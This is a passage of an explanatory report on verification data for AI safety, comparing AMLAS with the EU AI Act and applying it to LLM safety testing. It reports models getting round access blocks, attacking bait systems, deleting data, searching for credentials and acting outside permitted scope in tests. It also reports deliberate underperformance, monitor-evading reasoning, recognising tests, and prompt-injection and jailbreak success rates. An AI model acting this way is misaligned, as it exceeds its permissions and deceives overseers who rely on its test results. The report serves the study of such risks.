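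| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Evidence on known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Largely left to the company's safety process | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Representative, complete and independent, among other properties | The data sets | Where the safety analysis calls for them |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Enough to support the safety case | The assessor | The safety case must address rare events |
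| AMLAS | Voluntary guidance | Relevant and accurate | The verification data and team, according to risk | Strongly recommended |

### Where AMLAS really differs

Some of the conflict is only about wording. A hospital that asks for representative X-rays may only mean X-rays from patients and machines like its own. AMLAS also requires this, but calls it relevance. The difference over completeness is also smaller than it seems. Under EASA's definition, engineers specify how much of the operating domain the data must cover, and the AI Act requires completeness only as far as possible. AMLAS does not require completeness, but still calls for the team to justify each gap.

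AMLAS and Article 10 still differ on gaps that would be easy to fill. Suppose the verification data has no calls from people with a speech aid, and a charity offers the company 300 recordings of such calls. Under AMLAS, the company could decline them if it could argue that the gap doesn't affect safety, but it would then be hard to claim under Article 10 that the data was as complete as possible.

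Article 10 of the AI Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, while AMLAS derives its tests from safety hazards. A team that looks for dangerous failures might never test whether the software keeps callers with a regional accent waiting ten seconds longer, if the delay endangers no one. A representative sample with enough of these callers could reveal the delay.

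The most important disagreement is over what the test has to establish. Article 10 and the FDA call for a sample from which someone can estimate how the system will perform for the people who use it. Under AMLAS, the test has to show whether the model meets its requirement in each condition, so the proportions of the conditions in the test data hardly matter. A model could pass either test and fail the other, because a failure in a rare condition barely changes the result of a representative test, and a test of listed conditions can miss a failure in a common condition that nobody listed.

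AMLAS is stricter than the Act on rare hazards. A company could satisfy the wording of Article 10(3) with a random sample that contains too few images of a rare condition to support any claim about it. Keeping both a random set and a hard set would satisfy the Act and AMLAS, but the extra cost falls mainly on small companies, which may be able to afford only one. If Article 10 covers its system, such a company should probably start with the random set, because the law requires representative data, and then spend any remaining money on data for the conditions where a failure would do the most harm.

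## Does the approach work for large language models?

The approach works fairly well when a company uses a large language model (LLM) for one narrow task, and much less well when people can ask the model for anything. LLMs generate text, and can work as chatbots or as agents that run programs and send emails. Paterson and colleagues state that their work mainly concerns conventional models, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models like LLMs.

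Suppose a company uses an LLM only to sort written emergency messages into five levels of urgency. The company can describe the operating domain, list features such as language, spelling and length, and ask clinicians for the right level for each message. It can then build verification data much as it would for a stop-sign detector. But if the same model runs a public chatbot, no table of conditions could describe its use, because one conversation may include a tax question, a request for a poem and a confession of suicidal thoughts.

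Small differences in wording can also matter more than the features a tester would think to list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the model worked on simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

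Many requests also have no clear correct answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies to people in distress agreed 71–77% of the time. If each reply is either acceptable or not, and two clinicians make independent errors equally often, 74% agreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time. One clinician's labels therefore can't support a claim that the model fails in fewer than 1% of cases.

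### Difficult safety sets

Developers of LLMs have nevertheless started to test their models on deliberately difficult cases, much as AMLAS recommends. In October 2025, OpenAI described three sets of more than 1,000 conversations each, one on severe mental health symptoms, one on suicide and self-harm, and one on emotional reliance on the chatbot. It chose conversations that were likely to get a bad reply, because a set on which models score nearly 100% can't show further progress. It warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use.

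The table compares an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with the previous version. The fourth column follows from the third.

| Topic | Share of all messages | Acceptable replies on the hard set, before and after | Fall in bad replies on the hard set | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.01% | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% |
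| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 50%, 97% | 94% | 80% |

The hard sets exaggerated the improvement on two of the three topics. The estimates for real use are uncertain, and the one for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the same time. OpenAI gives only the relative fall in bad replies in real use, so an outsider can't work out how many remain.

OpenAI has good reasons not to rely on ordinary conversations alone. A random sample would need about three million messages to include 299 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. An automatic filter can search for them, but one that found 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 11 false alarms for every real case it found. A team would therefore also struggle to measure what share of use a condition makes up, which it needs for a weighted estimate.

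OpenAI continues the practice in the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026. The main safety sets are built around cases that existing models handled badly and contain difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI again warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Another set consists of conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model, and OpenAI expects far more errors on these than in normal use.

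OpenAI also tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Automated attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this selection partly explains those models' low scores.

Unlike a natural hazard such as fog, an attacker can also try again after failing. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A requirement for resistance to attack should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

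### When a harder set is no longer hard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added difficult cases after its standard test of harmful requests became too easy. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of these requests, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls the test saturated. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced harder, experimental tests with Opus 4.6, for both harmful and harmless requests. It needs both because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

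The new set soon had the same problem. The standard test had 5,000 prompts in each category and the harder one had 1,000. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, scored 97.84% on the standard test and 99.14% on the harder one. Its poor result on the standard test came almost entirely from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed on more than 25%, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. The overall score hardly shows this weakness, and the prompts meant to be harder evidently did not expose it or diluted it.

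Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) again reports a slightly lower score than for the previous model, mainly because the new model did worse on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. These results suggest that a team should keep test cases that seem easy, since a new model may fail on them.

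### Replaying real tasks

Developers can replay records of past use with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it removed the last turn of the conversation and had the new model write a replacement. Another LLM simulated the tool responses, so the model could not damage anything real. An automatic monitor rated the model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting stored data without asking.

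GPT-6 Astra received 34 level 3 ratings (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). The table shows these rates alongside results from tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a forbidden system planted as bait | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
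| Acts at level 3 in replayed tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, some of them minor, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a reader who took the first three rows as forecasts would expect far too many serious incidents and probably too large an improvement. If the counts for the replayed tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

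The replay also showed that GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor, although most kinds of misbehaviour became less common.

Neither model received a level 4 rating, the rating for actions that are part of a broader plan against users' interests. Zero cases in 54,218 imply, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 18,000. This bound holds only for tasks like these and only if the monitor detects such behaviour.

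The monitor is probably the weakest part of the evidence. It rates a model using its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to the same system card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the fall in level 3 ratings could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers' tasks, so it treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company.

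### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A popular chatbot can answer more questions in a minute than a test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict failures at that scale from a small test in which none occurred. An LLM can give a different answer each time it receives the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a bad answer. A query that got a safe answer in the test might produce a dangerous one once in 1,000 attempts. The method uses these probabilities, which are more informative than a list of passes and failures.

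The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw m queries at random from the expected use and estimate the probability p of a bad answer to each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

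(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. The method assumes the scores behave this way.

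Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 3/4. If this pattern continues, each further tenfold increase will multiply the exponent by 3/4 again.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
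| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

The method can also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces a bad answer, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. An LLM wrote 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

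The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a company that handles billions of queries can't ignore tiny probabilities.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce a bad answer more than half the time.

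The method works only if the tested queries come from the same distribution as those in use, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. The straight line must also continue beyond the data. The researchers checked this over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a test to billions of queries. The line depends on only ten queries, so another sample can give a rather different forecast.

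This method is unsuitable for a set of hard cases, because "the riskiest in 1,000" has to refer to 1,000 queries from real use. A team can still apply the method within one condition, for example to a random sample of conversations about self-harm.

Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the number needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops this idea for individual prompts. OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks addresses a different weakness, the mismatch between test queries and real ones, but it counts failures directly and doesn't extrapolate to rarer failures.

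### Test questions in the training data

An LLM's training data covers a large part of the public internet, so it may include any published test or a forum discussion of the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was for some time the standard test of LLMs' coding ability. A model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

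That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. As with any set of apparent failures, the cases that looked hardest included many labelling errors. The two faults also make high scores suspect, because a correct solution may still fail the faulty tests, while a model may pass them by remembering the published solution. Gains beyond about 84% could therefore come from memory as much as from skill.

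Private and newly written tests are the obvious remedy. OpenAI built several of its GPT-6 Astra tests after training had finished. In one, a second model blocks an action, and the first must not try to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This resembles using separate hospitals or streets, because it tests whether the model resists an unfamiliar attacker as well as unfamiliar prompts.

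These precautions separate the data but leave the developer in charge of the test. Outside testers are more independent, but they may have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, it also had high-volume access to a version with a visible chain of thought. Frequent releases also mean that a private test set is soon reused unless someone keeps writing new cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

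### Models that recognise a test

An LLM may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A stop-sign detector, by contrast, processes a tester's photograph like any other image. OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, the test should be treated much like one the model saw in training. During tests, some agents have also looked for information about how they would be scored.

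More unusual tests are probably easier to recognise. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It did so in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, while the rate in the original records, which came from several models, was 0.76%, so even the replay was not fully convincing. When another LLM had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

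Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the November system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic looks for such awareness inside the model as well as in its text. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.

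How much this distorts the results depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share f of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests it doesn't recognise is f/(1 − s). This true rate is twice the measured one when s is 50%, and 100 times as high when s is 99%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no information about its behaviour elsewhere. The calculation assumes that recognised and unrecognised tests would otherwise be equally likely to prompt misbehaviour.

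Nobody can read s directly from a model's text, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that this model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 ratings than its predecessor when OpenAI left out the Codex tasks in which either model mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that the models recognised tests without saying so.

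Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether AISI's cybersecurity exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it knew they weren't real, the test overstates the danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is so, and OpenAI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. The objection seems right, since a reader can't correct a result knowing only how often the model recognized the test.

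To be relevant, verification data must therefore also resemble real use in its style. A prompt can describe a situation that could occur in use and still be irrelevant as evidence if the model can detect from its style that the situation is invented. A team can start from real conversations and change them as little as possible, as OpenAI did with the Codex tasks, but real conversations contain few of the extreme situations that the team most needs to test.

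### Coverage in safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases for the most capable ("frontier") models usually organise their evidence by the ways the model could cause harm rather than by its conditions of use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, sets out an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Developers list the ways an attacker could use the model, derive tasks to represent each one, and test the model on those tasks. Coverage therefore depends on how complete the list is and how well the tasks represent the attacks.

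A gap or fault in such a test has different consequences from a fault in a test of a stop-sign detector, because when the safety argument is that the model *can't* do something, failing the test counts in the model's favour. Tests that reject correct solutions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, would make the model look safer than it is. The model would also look safer if it underperformed on purpose, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when told to. The argument also fails once the model has the ability. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, so OpenAI has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

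Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right dangers. This claim has a similar role to AMLAS's claim G5.9, that the data are sufficient.

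That claim is difficult to support with data. The estimates of what a sample leaves out rely on kinds of failure that have appeared at least once, and the most serious kinds may never have appeared. Anthropic lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some misbehaviour confined to particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are effectively open defeaters, though Anthropic does not use the term. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hard to count as independent because the assessment is about Claude models.

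In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, York's Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) extend their own approach to general-purpose models. They propose a safety case for the whole system in its setting, whether it contains a narrow model or a frontier one. This helps most when the setting is limited. A hospital that uses an LLM to draft discharge letters can list the hazards, require a doctor to check each letter and test the model on difficult cases. The developer of a public chatbot has to make its argument for every setting at once, including those users have not yet thought of.
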